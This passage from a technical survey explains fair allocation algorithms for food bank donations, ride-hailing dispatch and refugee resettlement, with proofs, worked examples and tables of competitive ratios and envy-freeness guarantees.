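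Like a quota, the rule can produce a Pareto-dominated assignment. With the 75% minimum, a household in the second block might want an empty flat in the first. Moving the household would harm nobody, but it would raise the cost from 72 to 74, so the flat would stay empty under the rule.

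## Food donations arriving one at a time: envy between classes

Most of the rules so far require information about the whole market before a matching is chosen, which food banks often don't have. According to *Multi-Period Donation Allocation for Food Banks under Stochastic Capacity and Supply* (2026), Feeding America, a US charity, has a network of 200 food banks that help about 49 million people a year, and their future supply is highly uncertain. Much of the food also spoils quickly. *Online Fair Allocation of Perishable Resources* (2024) reports that fresh produce made up 29% of the food that the Los Angeles Regional Food Bank distributed in 2024. A food bank may give vegetables to one community today, then receive a delivery tomorrow that suits only that same community.

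### Rejected truckloads in Indiana

For *Automating Food Drop* (2024), Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma worked with an Indiana programme that finds food banks for truckloads of food that would otherwise go to landfill. An employee used to choose a food bank for each driver by hand, and a small share of the food banks received most of the donations. An automated system started in April 2024.

For each load, the system finds the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination. It picks whichever has received less food so far per food-insecure person it serves. The driver never travels more than three times the length of the shortest route that passes through a food bank. If that route has length L, the food bank nearest the start is at most L away, so driving there, returning to the start and going on to the destination takes at most 3L. The same reasoning applies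 to the food bank nearest the destination.

Mertzanidis and colleagues prove that no rule with a lower limit on drivers' detours can also guarantee meaningful fairness between food banks. The typical detour is much shorter than the limit. In simulations for Indiana, drivers travelled 12% further than necessary on average, and the amount of food per person soon became almost equal across food banks.

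The fairness guarantee assumes that drivers' journeys start and end in each area roughly in proportion to the number of food-insecure people there, and that everyone values the food equally. Research on online matching drops both assumptions and allows for recipients who differ in what they can use and donations that arrive in the worst possible order.

### Matching without knowing what comes next

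In online matching, the organiser knows the recipients from the start, but donations arrive one at a time. As each one arrives, the organiser learns which recipients want it and must immediately give it to one of them or discard it. Each recipient can take one donation, worth 1 if they want it and 0 otherwise, so total utility is the number of recipients served. A rule's competitive ratio is the share of the best total in hindsight that the rule guarantees for every sequence of donations.

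A rule is non-wasteful if it never discards a donation that some unserved recipient wants. Every non-wasteful rule has a competitive ratio of at least 1/2, meaning it makes at least half as many pairings as the best matching. For each pairing in the best matching, the rule must have used the donation, served the recipient, or both, because otherwise it would have wasted the donation. Each pairing the rule makes overlaps with at most two pairings in the best matching, one that shares its donation and one that shares its recipient, so the best matching has at most twice as many pairings.

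If donations must stay whole, no rule without randomness can guarantee serving more than half as many shelters as possible. Suppose two shelters want the first donation, and only the one that gets it wants the second. The rule serves one shelter, although giving the first donation to the other shelter would have allowed it to serve both.

A random method called Ranking does better. It puts the recipients in a random order once at the start, then gives each donation to the highest-ranked unserved recipient who wants it. *An Economic-Based Analysis of RANKING for Online Bipartite Matching* (2018) gives a simple proof that Ranking achieves, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible total. Choosing a recipient at random each time guarantees only about half of the best total.

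Feige (2018), in *Tighter bounds for online bipartite matching*, reviews the proof that no online rule can guarantee a larger share in large markets, even if it can split donations. A hard case has n recipients and n donations. Everyone wants the first donation, and one fewer recipient wants each later one. With hindsight, the organiser could serve everyone by giving each donation to the recipient who is about to drop out. Without knowing who that is, the organiser can do no better than split each donation equally among those who want it. After k donations, each remaining recipient has received

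1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1) ≈ ln(n/(n − k)).

This reaches 1 when k is about (1 − 1/e)n. The remaining recipients are then full, and nobody can use the rest of the food.

When a rule falls short of the best total, its matching is Pareto-dominated in hindsight, as with flats of equal value. But an online organiser cannot reroute donations that have already gone out.

### Envy, proportional shares and maximin shares

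*Class Fairness in Online Matching* (Hosseini, Huang and colleagues, 2022) divides the recipients into k classes, such as communities. The value of a matching to class i, V_i, is the number of class i's members served. V*_i(Y_j) is the largest number of class i's members that could be served with Y_j, the food that went to class j. Each fairness condition has a level α between 0 and 1, where 1 means the matching fully meets the condition.

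| Condition | What V_i must be for every class i |
|---|---|
| Class envy-freeness | At least α · V*_i(Y_j) for every other class j |
| Class envy-freeness up to one item | The same, after removing some one item from Y_j |
| Class proportionality | At least α times the class's proportional share |
| Class maximin share | At least α times the class's maximin share |

A class's proportional share is the value it places on the worst of k bundles when all the donations are divided to make that worst bundle as valuable to the class as possible. The maximin share is defined the same way, except that no donation can be split. The maximin share differs from the maximin rule, which compares the classes' utilities with each other.

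The "up to one item" version is necessary because two classes may want the same indivisible donation, and only one can have it. All four conditions treat classes equally regardless of size, so a community with many shelters has no stronger claim to a donation than one with few, although it may be able to use more food.

### Four donations and two classes

Suppose classes A and B have three recipients each, and four donations arrive in this order:

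| Donation | Wanted in class A by | Wanted in class B by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | b1 |
| 2 | a2 | b2 |
| 3 | a3 | b3 |
| 4 | a1 | b1 |

If the organiser discards all four donations, neither class has anything for the other to envy. This empty matching is fully class envy-free, but it wastes all the food. With hindsight, the organiser could give donations 1 and 2 to a1 and a2, and donations 3 and 4 to b3 and b1. This matching wastes nothing, and it is also class envy-free because each class serves two members and could serve only two with the other class's food.

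When donations arrive one at a time, a non-wasteful rule can't guarantee full envy-freeness, even up to one item. Suppose donation 1 goes to a1. Donation 2 must then go to b2, because otherwise class B would have nothing while class A had two donations that B could use. Donation 3 can go to either class, so suppose it goes to b3. Only a1 and b1 want donation 4, and a1 already has one, so it goes to b1. Class A now has one donation and class B has three. Even if one of B's donations were removed, class A could serve two of its members with the other two. If donation 3 had gone to a3 instead, a fourth donation that suited only a2 and b2 would have caused the same problem for class B.

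This matching serves four recipients, the most possible, so measuring total utility does not reveal the unfairness. In a later version of the paper, Hosseini and colleagues point out that applying the "up to one item" test to individuals would not reveal it either, because nobody receives more than one item, just as nobody in a marriage market receives more than one partner.

The difficulty comes from not knowing which donations will arrive later. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations When Valuations Don't Add Up* (2020) proves that if the organiser knows all the items in advance, envy-freeness up to one item is compatible with the highest total utility for valuations of this kind. *Fairness and Efficiency in Online Class Matching* (Hajiaghayi, Chashm Jahan and colleagues, 2024) proves that maximising the product of the classes' values also achieves this envy-freeness. If one class envied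 another by more than one item, the envied class would have at least two more items, and moving a suitable one to the envious class would raise the product, unless another class had nothing.

### Taking turns with whole donations

For donations that must stay whole, Hosseini and colleagues propose an algorithm called Match-and-Shift:

1. Put the classes in a queue.
2. When a donation arrives, find the first class in the queue with an unserved member who wants it.
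3. Give the donation to any such member and move that class to the back of the queue.

A class that can't use a donation keeps its place in the queue. The algorithm is non-wasteful, so it achieves at least half the maximum total utility. It also guarantees a 1/2-approximation of both class envy-freeness up to one item and the class maximin share.

To see why it limits envy, suppose class i receives t donations. Its t served members could use at most t of class j's donations. Its unserved members may want some of the others, but class j can receive such a donation only when it is ahead of class i in the queue. Class i must then receive a donation before class j can get another, so class j gets at most t + 1 such donations. If we remove one of these, class i could serve at most t + t = 2t members with class j's food, twice as many as it serves with its own.

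The four-donation example shows that no deterministic, non-wasteful algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2 on this measure. Class A serves one member but could serve two with B's food, even after one of B's donations is removed. The same limit applies to the maximin share, because class A could split the food into two bundles worth 2 each (donations 1 and 2, and donations 3 and 4) but receives a value of only 1. Letting each class redistribute its own donations at the end would not help, because each class already uses them as well as it can.

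### Splitting each donation

If the organiser can divide donations, Hosseini and colleagues' second algorithm, Equal-Filling, gives stronger guarantees. Each recipient can take at most one unit of food in total. When a donation arrives, the algorithm splits it equally among the classes that have members who want it and still have room. If a class runs out of room, the others share what remains. Within each class, the food goes first to the members who have received least.

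In the four-donation example, the algorithm splits every donation in half between the classes. Recipients a1 and b1 get a full unit each and the other four get half a unit each, so each class receives 2 units. This allocation is fully class envy-free and wastes nothing.

In general, Equal-Filling guarantees a level of 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) for both class envy-freeness and class proportionality, but still only 1/2 for total utility.

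The proof for envy-freeness compares members by how full they are. Let f(θ) be the number of members of class i who end up with at least θ units of food, so V_i is the integral of f from 0 to 1. Members with at least θ could get at most 1 each from class j's food, or f(θ) in total. Members with less than θ always had room, so class i received at least as much as class j of every donation they wanted. That food went to members who had less than θ at the time, so it adds up to at most the integral of f from 0 to θ. Therefore

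V*_i(Y_j) ≤ ∫₀^θ f(z) dz + f(θ) for every θ between 0 and 1.

Multiplying both sides by e^(θ−1) and integrating over θ turns the left-hand side into (1 − 1/e) · V*_i(Y_j) and the right-hand side into V_i.

No deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e for class proportionality or total utility. With a single class, the proportional share equals the maximum total utility, so the limit for ordinary online matching applies to both.

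Hosseini and colleagues prove that no deterministic, non-wasteful algorithm can guarantee more than 3/4 envy-freeness. In their example, each class has three recipients, and two from each class want the first two donations. Suppose class B gets at most half of this food. Then at least one of the two class B recipients who want it gets at most half a unit. The next two donations suit everyone in class A but only the other of those two recipients in class B. Class B ends up with at most 1.5 units, although it could have used 2 units of class A's food.

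### Using randomness to keep donations whole

When donations must stay whole, a randomised algorithm can guarantee more class proportionality than any deterministic one can. Hosseini and colleagues run a version of Equal-Filling in the background and use its fractions to guide a random choice of recipient. They coordinate successive choices with a technique called online correlated selection. A recipient whose fractions add up to 1 has at least an 81% chance of being selected at some point, compared with at least 63% if the draws are independent. This raises the guarantee for class proportionality to 0.593 on average. The paper left open whether a randomised, non-wasteful algorithm could also limit class envy.

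Hajiaghayi and colleagues proposed a simple randomized algorithm. For each donation, it picks a class at random from those with an unserved member who wants the donation, then picks one such member of that class at random. They showed that it guarantees a 1/2-approximation for class envy-freeness, class proportionality and total utility.

These guarantees apply to expected values. If two classes want a single donation, tossing a coin is fully envy-free by this measure because each class receives half a donation on average, even though only one class actually gets it. Match-and-Shift's weaker "up to one item" guarantee holds for every matching it produces.

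The 2024 paper also lowered the upper limits on envy-freeness for non-wasteful algorithms. For whole donations, the limit is (e² − 1)/(e² + 1), or about 0.761, even for randomized algorithms. The example used to show this combines the hard case for online matching with a second class that can use every donation. If each class has an equal chance of getting each donation, the first class gets about 43% of them before its remaining members are all full, and the second gets the other 57%. With hindsight, the first class could have used all of the second's donations, so its envy-freeness level is 43/57, or about 0.76. The paper proves that no other non-wasteful algorithm does better in this example. For deterministic algorithms that split donations, the paper lowers the limit from 3/4 to 0.677.

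### How much total utility fairness costs

Hajiaghayi and colleagues also prove that a non-wasteful algorithm that achieves class envy-freeness at level α can guarantee at most 1/(1 + α) of the best total. To see why, suppose there are ten small classes with 10 recipients each and one large class with 100. First, 60 donations arrive that everyone wants. Later, for each small class, 10 donations arrive that only its members want.

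With hindsight, the best plan gives the first 60 donations to the large class and the other 100 to the small classes, serving 160 recipients. But an algorithm without information about the later donations must limit the small classes' envy of the large one. If α is 1/2, the small classes must receive at least 50 of the first 60. They then have room for only 50 of the later donations, so the total is at most 110, or 69% of the best possible. With more small classes, this share falls towards 1/(1 + 1/2), or 67%.

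This limit adds nothing when α is below about 0.58, because no online algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best total, even with no limit on envy. It also left open whether any algorithm could limit class envy while guaranteeing more than half the best total.

In May 2026, Borst and Springer showed in *Beyond the Half-Approximation* that this is possible. Their algorithm for divisible donations has a threshold γ between 0 and 1. While any recipient who wants the donation has less than γ units of food, the algorithm shares it equally among the classes that have such recipients. Each class gives its share to its member with the least food. Once everyone who wants the donation has at least γ units, the rest goes to whoever has the least, regardless of class.

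A threshold of 0 therefore ignores classes entirely, while a threshold of 1 is essentially Equal-Filling. In between, the algorithm guarantees

class envy-freeness at level 1 − e^(−γ), and a share 1 − e^(γ−1)/(γ + 1) of the best total.

The proof of envy-freeness is the same as the one for Equal-Filling, but uses only values of θ up to γ. The proof for total utility splits the credit for each bit of food between the donation and the recipient, so that any recipient and any donation they want have a combined credit of at least the guaranteed share. The best matching consists of separate pairs of this kind, so the total credit, which equals the total utility, is at least that share of the best total.

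When donations cannot be split, Borst and Springer use a method called Hybrid Ranking. Each recipient draws a random number between 0 and 1, and those whose number is at most γ form a priority group. If any unserved members of this group want a donation, the algorithm picks one of their classes at random and gives the donation to the first such member of that class in a fixed order. Otherwise, the donation goes to the lowest-numbered unserved recipient who wants it. The method guarantees the same share of the best total and, on average, class envy-freeness at level γ/2.

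They also prove a stronger upper limit for divisible donations. A non-wasteful algorithm with class envy-freeness at level α can guarantee at most

(1 + α − e^(α−1))/(1 + α)

of the best total. The example is similar to the one with ten small classes, but the later donations suit fewer and fewer members of each small class, so an online algorithm cannot use them all. The last column of the table applies this limit to the level of envy-freeness in the second column.

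| Threshold γ | Envy-freeness, divisible donations | Envy-freeness, whole donations | Guaranteed share of best total | Upper limit on that share, divisible donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Not knowing what will arrive reduces the guarantee more than fairness does. Without a fairness requirement, the organiser can guarantee only 63% of the best total. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 lowers this guarantee by less than 4 percentage points, and raising it from 0 to 1 lowers it by 13. The upper limit implies that non-wasteful algorithms cannot avoid about 6 of those 13 points at that level of fairness. These figures describe the worst case, and an actual food bank may do much better on both measures.

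### Envy in large random markets

Yokoyama and Igarashi (2025), in *Asymptotic Existence of Class Envy-free Matchings*, study typical markets instead of worst cases. All items are available from the start, unlike in online matching, and each recipient can value each item at any number from 0 to 1. They use a round-robin algorithm, in which classes take turns choosing the item that adds most to their total utility. After each choice, a class can redistribute its items among its members.

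A small example, with larger values for simplicity, shows how this can reduce envy:

| Recipient | Class | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| b1 | B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| b2 | B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Total utility is highest, at 13, if class A gets items 1 and 4 and class B gets items 2 and 3. B then has a utility of 3 but would get 4 from A's items, so it envies A. If A picks first in the round robin, A takes item 1, B takes item 4, A takes item 2 and B takes item 3. A then has a utility of 6 and B has 5, and neither would get more from the other's items. Total utility falls to 11, so the price of fairness is about 15%.

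Yokoyama and Igarashi prove that as the number of recipients grows, the probability that the round robin is both class envy-free and non-wasteful approaches 1. The result requires these conditions:

- Each recipient's value for each item is an independent draw from the same distribution. Its density must stay between two positive constants, so that no range of values is extremely rare or extremely common.
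- The number of items is at least the number of classes times two more than the size of the largest class. Two classes of 100 need at least 204 items, while classes of 50 and 150 need 304.
- No class is too small. The total number of recipients can grow at most in proportion to the smallest class's size raised to the power 5/4.
- The number of classes grows no faster than the twelfth root of the number of recipients. It must also exceed a minimum that depends on the distribution, though two classes are enough if all values are equally likely.

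For a fixed number of classes, even the utilitarian matching is class envy-free with probability approaching 1 if the number of items grows somewhat faster than the square of the number of recipients. With so many items, different classes are unlikely to have the same favourites, so each class can get the items it wants most and fairness doesn't reduce total utility.

Independence is the least realistic condition for a food bank, because many recipients may want the same fresh produce and members of a community may have similar tastes. When the conditions fail, the round robin still guarantees class envy-freeness up to one item at a level of 1/2. A food bank could use the round robin to divide the stock in its warehouse, but not to allocate each truckload before the next one arrives.

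## Ride-hailing: platform profit, drivers and riders

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft must find a driver within moments of a request, before they know which requests will come next. They can use records of past trips to predict roughly what to expect. The companies want profitable trips, drivers want well-paid trips that start nearby, and riders want a car quickly.

Esmaeili, Duppala and colleagues (2022), in *Rawlsian Fairness in Online Bipartite Matching*, treat platform profit, fairness to drivers and fairness to riders as three separate objectives. Each possible pairing of a driver and a rider has one value for the operator, one for the driver and one for the rider. The operator's objective is to maximize its expected total profit. On each side of the market, the objective is to maximize the average utility of the worst-off group (maximin). The title refers to the philosopher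 John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off.

### Setting matching rates in advance

The model is a form of online matching, with drivers in place of food recipients and riders in place of donations. Each driver can complete one trip, and the platform knows how likely each type of rider is to appear. A type might combine a group, a pick-up point and a destination.

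Before anyone arrives, the platform solves a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The solution gives each pairing a rate, the expected number of times the platform will offer that type of rider to that driver.

Suppose drivers A and B belong to different groups, and so do rider types 1 and 2. The platform expects one rider of each type, and nobody refuses a match. The pairings have these values:

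| Pairing | Operator | Driver | Rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| B and 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A and 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B and 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The rates for each driver can add up to at most 1, and so can the rates for each rider type. The platform solves the program once for each objective:

- **Profit:** A–1 and B–2 have a rate of 1, for a profit of 6.
- **Drivers:** A–1 and B–2 have a rate of 0.2, and A–2 and B–1 have a rate of 0.8. Both drivers then expect a utility of 2.6.
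- **Riders:** A–2 and B–1 have a rate of 1, which gives both riders 3.

If people can refuse, only expected acceptances count towards the limit of 1. The number of offers is also limited, because drivers and riders leave after too many failed attempts.

When a rider arrives, the algorithm picks one of the three solutions at random, with probability α for profit, β for drivers and γ for riders. It then uses that solution's rates to draw a driver, or a short list of drivers if the rider will tolerate several attempts. If α, β and γ are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the algorithm draws driver A for a type 1 rider 55% of the time and driver B 45%.

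This method can waste trips. If the algorithm draws a driver who is already busy, the rider may go unserved even though another driver is free. If the free driver gets no other trip and both the rider and that driver would have liked the match, the result is Pareto-dominated. Offering the rider to any free driver would avoid this, but it would also change how often drivers are free later, which the proofs depend on.

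### What the weights guarantee

The weights α, β and γ can add up to at most 1. Each guarantee is a competitive ratio, here a share of the best expected result with hindsight:

| Fairness between | Can people refuse? | Profit | Worst-off drivers | Worst-off riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, if the mix of riders stays the same over time | Yes | α/(2e) | β/(2e) | γ/(2e) |
| Groups, if the mix changes in a known way | No | α/2 | β/2 | γ/2 |
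| Individuals, in either case | No | α/2 | β/2 | γ/2 |

For individual fairness, each driver counts as a separate group, and so does the rider who arrives in each round. With a weight of 0.5 on profit and 0.25 each on fairness to drivers and riders, and with no refusals, the platform can guarantee 25% of the maximum profit and 12.5% of the best possible level for the worst-off driver and the worst-off rider. With refusals, these guarantees fall to about 9% and 5%.

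The factor of 1/2 comes from how often drivers are free. The algorithm averages the three solutions with weights α, β and γ to get a blended rate for each pairing, and aims to make each match at exactly half that rate. Each driver's blended rates add up to at most 1, so at half those rates, the chance that an earlier rider has already taken the driver is at most 50%. The driver is therefore free often enough to make the next match at half its rate too. The platform uses simulation to estimate in advance how often each driver will be free, and adjusts its offers accordingly.

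When people can refuse, the algorithm in the first row loses half because another driver on the short list may accept first. The further factor of 1/e, about 0.37, accounts for drivers who have already taken a trip or left after too many refusals.

### When the three interests conflict completely

Esmaeili and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee ratios that add up to more than 1. Their example has three drivers and three types of rider. Each of the nine possible pairings is worth 1 to the operator, the driver or the rider, and nothing to the other two. The operator values three pairings, each driver values a different one of another three, and each rider type values a different one of the last three.

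The drivers can complete only three trips in total. The operator's ratio is the expected number of trips it values, divided by three. The worst-off driver can do no better than the average driver, so the drivers' ratio is at most the number of trips they value divided by three. The same is true for riders. Every trip counts towards only one of these ratios, so the three ratios add up to at most 1.

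Fairness between groups can also conflict with fairness between individuals. Suppose drivers C and D belong to the same group, and the only trip is worth 1 to C and 99 to D. The group's average utility is highest if D always gets the trip. To maximise the lower of the two drivers' expected utilities, the platform must give C the trip 99% of the time, so that both expect 0.99. This reduces the group's average from 49.5 to 0.99. With more extreme values, the two ratios add up to barely more than 1, so Esmaeili and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can guarantee a sum above 1.

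### Earlier algorithms and the meaning of a sum of ratios

Two earlier papers combined profit with fairness to one side. In *Balancing the Tradeoff between Profit and Fairness in Rideshare Platforms*, Nanda, Xu and colleagues (2019) study peak hours, when drivers are scarce and can refuse riders. They cite a 2018 report that Black passengers waited 1 minute 43 seconds longer on average than white passengers. For fairness, they aim to maximize the share of requests served for the worst-served type of rider.

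Xu and Xu's *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare* (2020) studies quieter hours, when riders are scarce and can cancel on drivers they don't want. It cites a 2017 report that Black drivers earned $13.96 an hour and other drivers $16.08. Its objective is to maximize the lowest match rate among driver types.

Both algorithms draw from linear-program solutions in the same way, and their guarantees also depend on adjustable weights. The table gives the sum of the guaranteed ratios when the weights add up to 1:

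| | Nanda and colleagues | Xu and Xu | Esmaeili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Profit and riders | Profit and drivers | Profit, drivers and riders |
| Who can refuse | Drivers | Riders | Either side |
| Guaranteed sum | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.18, or 0.50 if nobody refuses |
| Upper limit on the sum | 0.63, if the drawing probabilities are fixed in advance | 1 | 1 |

The guaranteed sum adds the shares of maximum profit and maximum fairness that a platform can guarantee at the same time. With Xu and Xu's algorithm, a platform can guarantee 46% of the maximum profit and nothing on fairness, 23% of the maximum on each, or any split in between. The sum isn't a share of total utility, because one ratio is a percentage of profit and the other is a percentage of a match rate.

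The upper limit of 1 applies only to the worst case. If the same matching were best for everyone, an algorithm could score well on every objective at once.

Nanda and colleagues prove their limit with a single driver who leaves after one offer, accepted or not. The driver always accepts one type of rider but nearly always refuses many other types. Profit is highest if the offer goes to the type the driver always accepts. Fairness requires saving it almost entirely for the other types, because they need many more offers to have the same chance of a trip. The platform has to divide one offer between these aims. It also can't be sure the rider it is waiting for will arrive, which is why the limit is 63% rather than 100%.

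### Results with New York taxi records

All three papers tested their algorithms on records of yellow cab trips in New York from 2013. The records don't include race, so the researchers assigned people to "advantaged" and "disadvantaged" groups at random. They also had to assume how often people refuse each other, so the tests don't measure how much discrimination exists. Esmaeili and colleagues set the chance of acceptance at 60% between two advantaged people, 30% between two disadvantaged people and 10% otherwise.

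Esmaeili and colleagues took trips from one evening rush hour and repeatedly sampled 49 drivers and 172 requests. The operator's utility was the length of the trip. The driver's was the length of the trip minus the distance to the pick-up, and the rider's depended only on how close the driver was. The average ratios were:

| Rule | Profit | Worst-off drivers | Worst-off riders |
|---|---|---|---|
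| All weight on profit | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Half on profit, half on drivers | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Half on profit, half on riders | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| All weight on drivers | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| All weight on riders | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Simple rule favouring the worst-off group of drivers | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

These ratios are much higher than the worst-case guarantees. Moving half the weight from profit to drivers reduced profit by only 5% and raised the ratio for the worst-off drivers by 25%. Moving it to riders instead reduced profit by 28%. The difference is probably because the operator and the drivers both prefer long trips in this set-up, while riders care only about how far away the car is.

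The rule in the last row offers each trip to the group of drivers with the lowest average utility so far, starting with the member who would gain most. It did better for both drivers and riders than the algorithm that put all its weight on drivers, though it earned less profit. Xu and Xu also found that a simple rule favouring the least-matched drivers was usually the fairest. The main advantage of the sampling algorithms is that a platform can adjust the balance and knows the worst case.

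### Spreading fairness over a month

In *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019) compared drivers' accumulated utility over time instead of requiring every match to be fair, because a driver who gets a poor trip in the morning may get a good one in the afternoon. They used a month of records from a taxi platform in a large Asian city, with 1,462 drivers and 231,268 trips.

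The platform always sent the nearest available driver. The lower-earning half of the drivers received 28% of all income, and the top fifth received 40%. Because drivers were available far more often than riders needed them, much of the inequality depended on who happened to be near the next request.

Sühr and colleagues replayed these requests under other rules. Under the simplest, the available driver with the lowest accumulated utility chose a trip first, then the next lowest, and so on. A second method solved an optimisation problem for each batch of requests. It tried to bring every driver closer to the highest total so far while also keeping pick-up distances short, with an adjustable weight on each aim. Compared with sending the nearest driver, the results were:

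| Rule | Drivers' total utility | Inequality between drivers | Total distance to pick-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off driver chooses first | −41% | −99.6% | +190% |
| Optimised, all weight on drivers | +0.3% | −13% | −1.3% |
| Optimised, equal weights | +1.0% | −2.5% | −4.3% |
| Optimised, all weight on riders | +1.0% | +1.6% | −4.6% |

Letting the worst-off driver choose first made drivers' totals almost equal, but at a far lower level. Paid distance stayed at about 2.05 million kilometres, while unpaid distance to pick-ups rose from 0.37 million to 1.06 million because the worst-off driver was often far away.

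Fairness did not cause the optimised versions' gains, because the version with no weight on drivers' equality gained just as much. Sühr and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the data, in which drivers happened to end up closer to later customers. Comparing the optimised versions with each other is a better test of the effect of fairness. Moving all the weight from riders to drivers reduced inequality modestly, by about 14%, but it also slightly reduced drivers' total utility, by 0.7%, and lengthened pick-ups by 3.4%.

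Equalising drivers' total monthly utility penalises those who work longer hours, because they get less utility per hour. Sühr and colleagues therefore tried to equalise utility per unit of time on the platform. When they gave this aim all the weight, inequality in hourly utility became more than five times as large. Their method compared every driver with the highest hourly rate so far, even after the driver who earned it had gone offline. A single trip raises a new driver's average much more than an experienced driver's, so the method kept favouring new drivers, and those who had worked longest received almost nothing. Giving equal weight to riders' pick-up distances avoided this failure.

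### Sending the poorest nearby driver

Bokányi and Hannák (2019), in *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, simulated a 40-hour week in a city with a square grid of streets. All the drivers were equally capable and worked the same hours, yet sending the nearest driver to each request often gave them very different incomes. Inequality was greatest when there were many cars and few requests.

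They then tried sending the driver within one kilometre of the rider who had earned the least so far. The distance limit avoids the very long pick-ups that made Sühr and colleagues' simplest rule so costly. The rule reduced inequality in every city layout they tested without lowering average income.

In one layout, the poorest-driver rule even raised average income. Most trips there began near the centre and ended further out, as they might in the evening. Under the nearest-driver rule, cars in the centre got most of the new requests. Each trip took a car outwards, where there were few requests, so more and more drivers became stranded. These drivers also had low incomes, so the poorest-driver rule was more likely to choose one who was still within a kilometre of a request, which kept more of the fleet in use.

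The gain came from moving cars back to where riders needed them, and there are other ways to do that. When Bokányi and Hannák kept the nearest-driver rule but had empty cars drive back towards the centre, average income in this layout rose by almost 200% and the Gini coefficient fell from 0.22 to 0.07. In cities where trips began and ended in the same areas, driving back to the centre increased inequality.

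### Pooled rides and adjustable bonuses

Pooling, in which one car carries several riders who booked separately, makes the effects of a fairness rule harder to predict. Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021), in *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, compared four objectives using New York taxi requests. One maximised drivers' total income minus a penalty for differences between their incomes.

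With 50 drivers, this objective served more riders than the standard method, both overall and in the worst-served neighbourhood, probably because it favoured short trips, which left time for more of them. With 200 drivers, there were not enough short trips, and maximising the number of requests served worked better. The penalty narrowed the income gap between drivers by lowering incomes generally, and the lowest earners made no more under any objective than under the standard method.

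Raman and colleagues therefore also tried redistributing income without changing the matching. Each driver keeps a fixed share of their income and pays the rest into a common pool. The platform divides the pool using each driver's Shapley value as a guide to their contribution. This doesn't reduce total income if drivers behave as before, but a driver who keeps less of each fare has less reason to seek out good trips.

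Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2023), in *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, developed a method that a platform can add to its existing software and adjust at any time. Their "incentives" are bonuses in the algorithm's score for a match, not payments to drivers. For riders, the bonus for a request is

β × (average service rate − service rate on this route).

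If the platform serves 70% of requests on average but only 50% on a particular route, each request on that route gets a bonus of 0.2β. Routes with above-average service get a penalty, except in one version that omits penalties. A similar bonus favours drivers with below-average incomes. In simulations, the best version was much fairer than Raman and colleagues' method and served nearly as many riders as a system that ignored fairness.

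### Evidence from live platforms

*Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) uses public trip records from Chicago to study real drivers. The records don't identify drivers, so the researchers used a simulation to group trips into plausible working days. They found that earnings surged in early 2021 and then fluctuated, and that drivers' inflation-adjusted income fell. They also found gaps between drivers that probably came from matching rules or regional fares, but the two causes are hard to separate with these data.

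*FairFare* (2025) describes a web tool that collects data from drivers who agree to share it. Labour organisers can use the tool to estimate the platform's share of each passenger's payment, which the matching models usually represent only by trip length or an assumed profit.

*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) uses a natural experiment at Lyft to study pay rules, comparing drivers affected by a change with others who had behaved similarly the year before. Its measures include miles driven, tips, waiting times and cancellations. Such a study can show how drivers respond to a policy, but changing what drivers earn or know about their pay is different from changing who gets the next trip.

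Simulations of fair dispatch mostly leave out how drivers and passengers would respond to it. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers and passengers might decline matches they accept in the model. A driver sent on a long, unpaid journey to a pick-up might refuse or switch to a competing app. If the platform equalises total income, drivers have less reason to work extra hours. If it favours the poorest driver, a driver might turn down short trips to keep their income low until a long one comes along.

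Drivers already adapt to platform rules. Nanda and colleagues cite a report that some Uber drivers started the trip just before picking up the passenger, because the app revealed the destination once the trip had started. Others avoided the cancellation penalty by delaying until the passenger cancelled. Algorithms that treat the chance of refusal as fixed can't predict such tactics.

If a company tested a fair dispatch rule on half the drivers in a city, any extra trips they received might come from the other half, and comparing the two groups would then exaggerate the benefit. The company could avoid this problem by switching the whole city between the old and new rules in different weeks, but each period would have to be long enough for drivers to change their habits.

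## Refugee resettlement: employment overall and by group

A resettlement agency, like a ride-hailing platform, has to match people as they arrive, but its placements have much longer-lasting effects than a ride. The town where a refugee family first lives strongly affects whether its members find work, so some agencies now use predicted employment as the utility of a placement. The classes are groups of refugees who share a country of origin, age bracket or level of education.

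### How agencies place families

In the United States, the president sets an annual limit on admissions and the federal government decides which refugees to admit. About ten national agencies divide the new cases among themselves and place them with local partners, called affiliates. A case is usually a family, which has to stay together. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the main restrictions on placement. Families who already have relatives or friends in the country must go near them. An agency can send any other family to any affiliate that has room and the right services, such as a translator or support for single parents. Each affiliate can take a limited number of people each year.

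The government assesses agencies on how many refugees have a job within 90 days of arrival. *Dynamic Matching with Post-allocation Service and its Application to Refugee Resettlement* (Bansak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the main measure of integration reported to Congress. Agencies therefore had a reason to maximise employment and years of records they could use to predict it.

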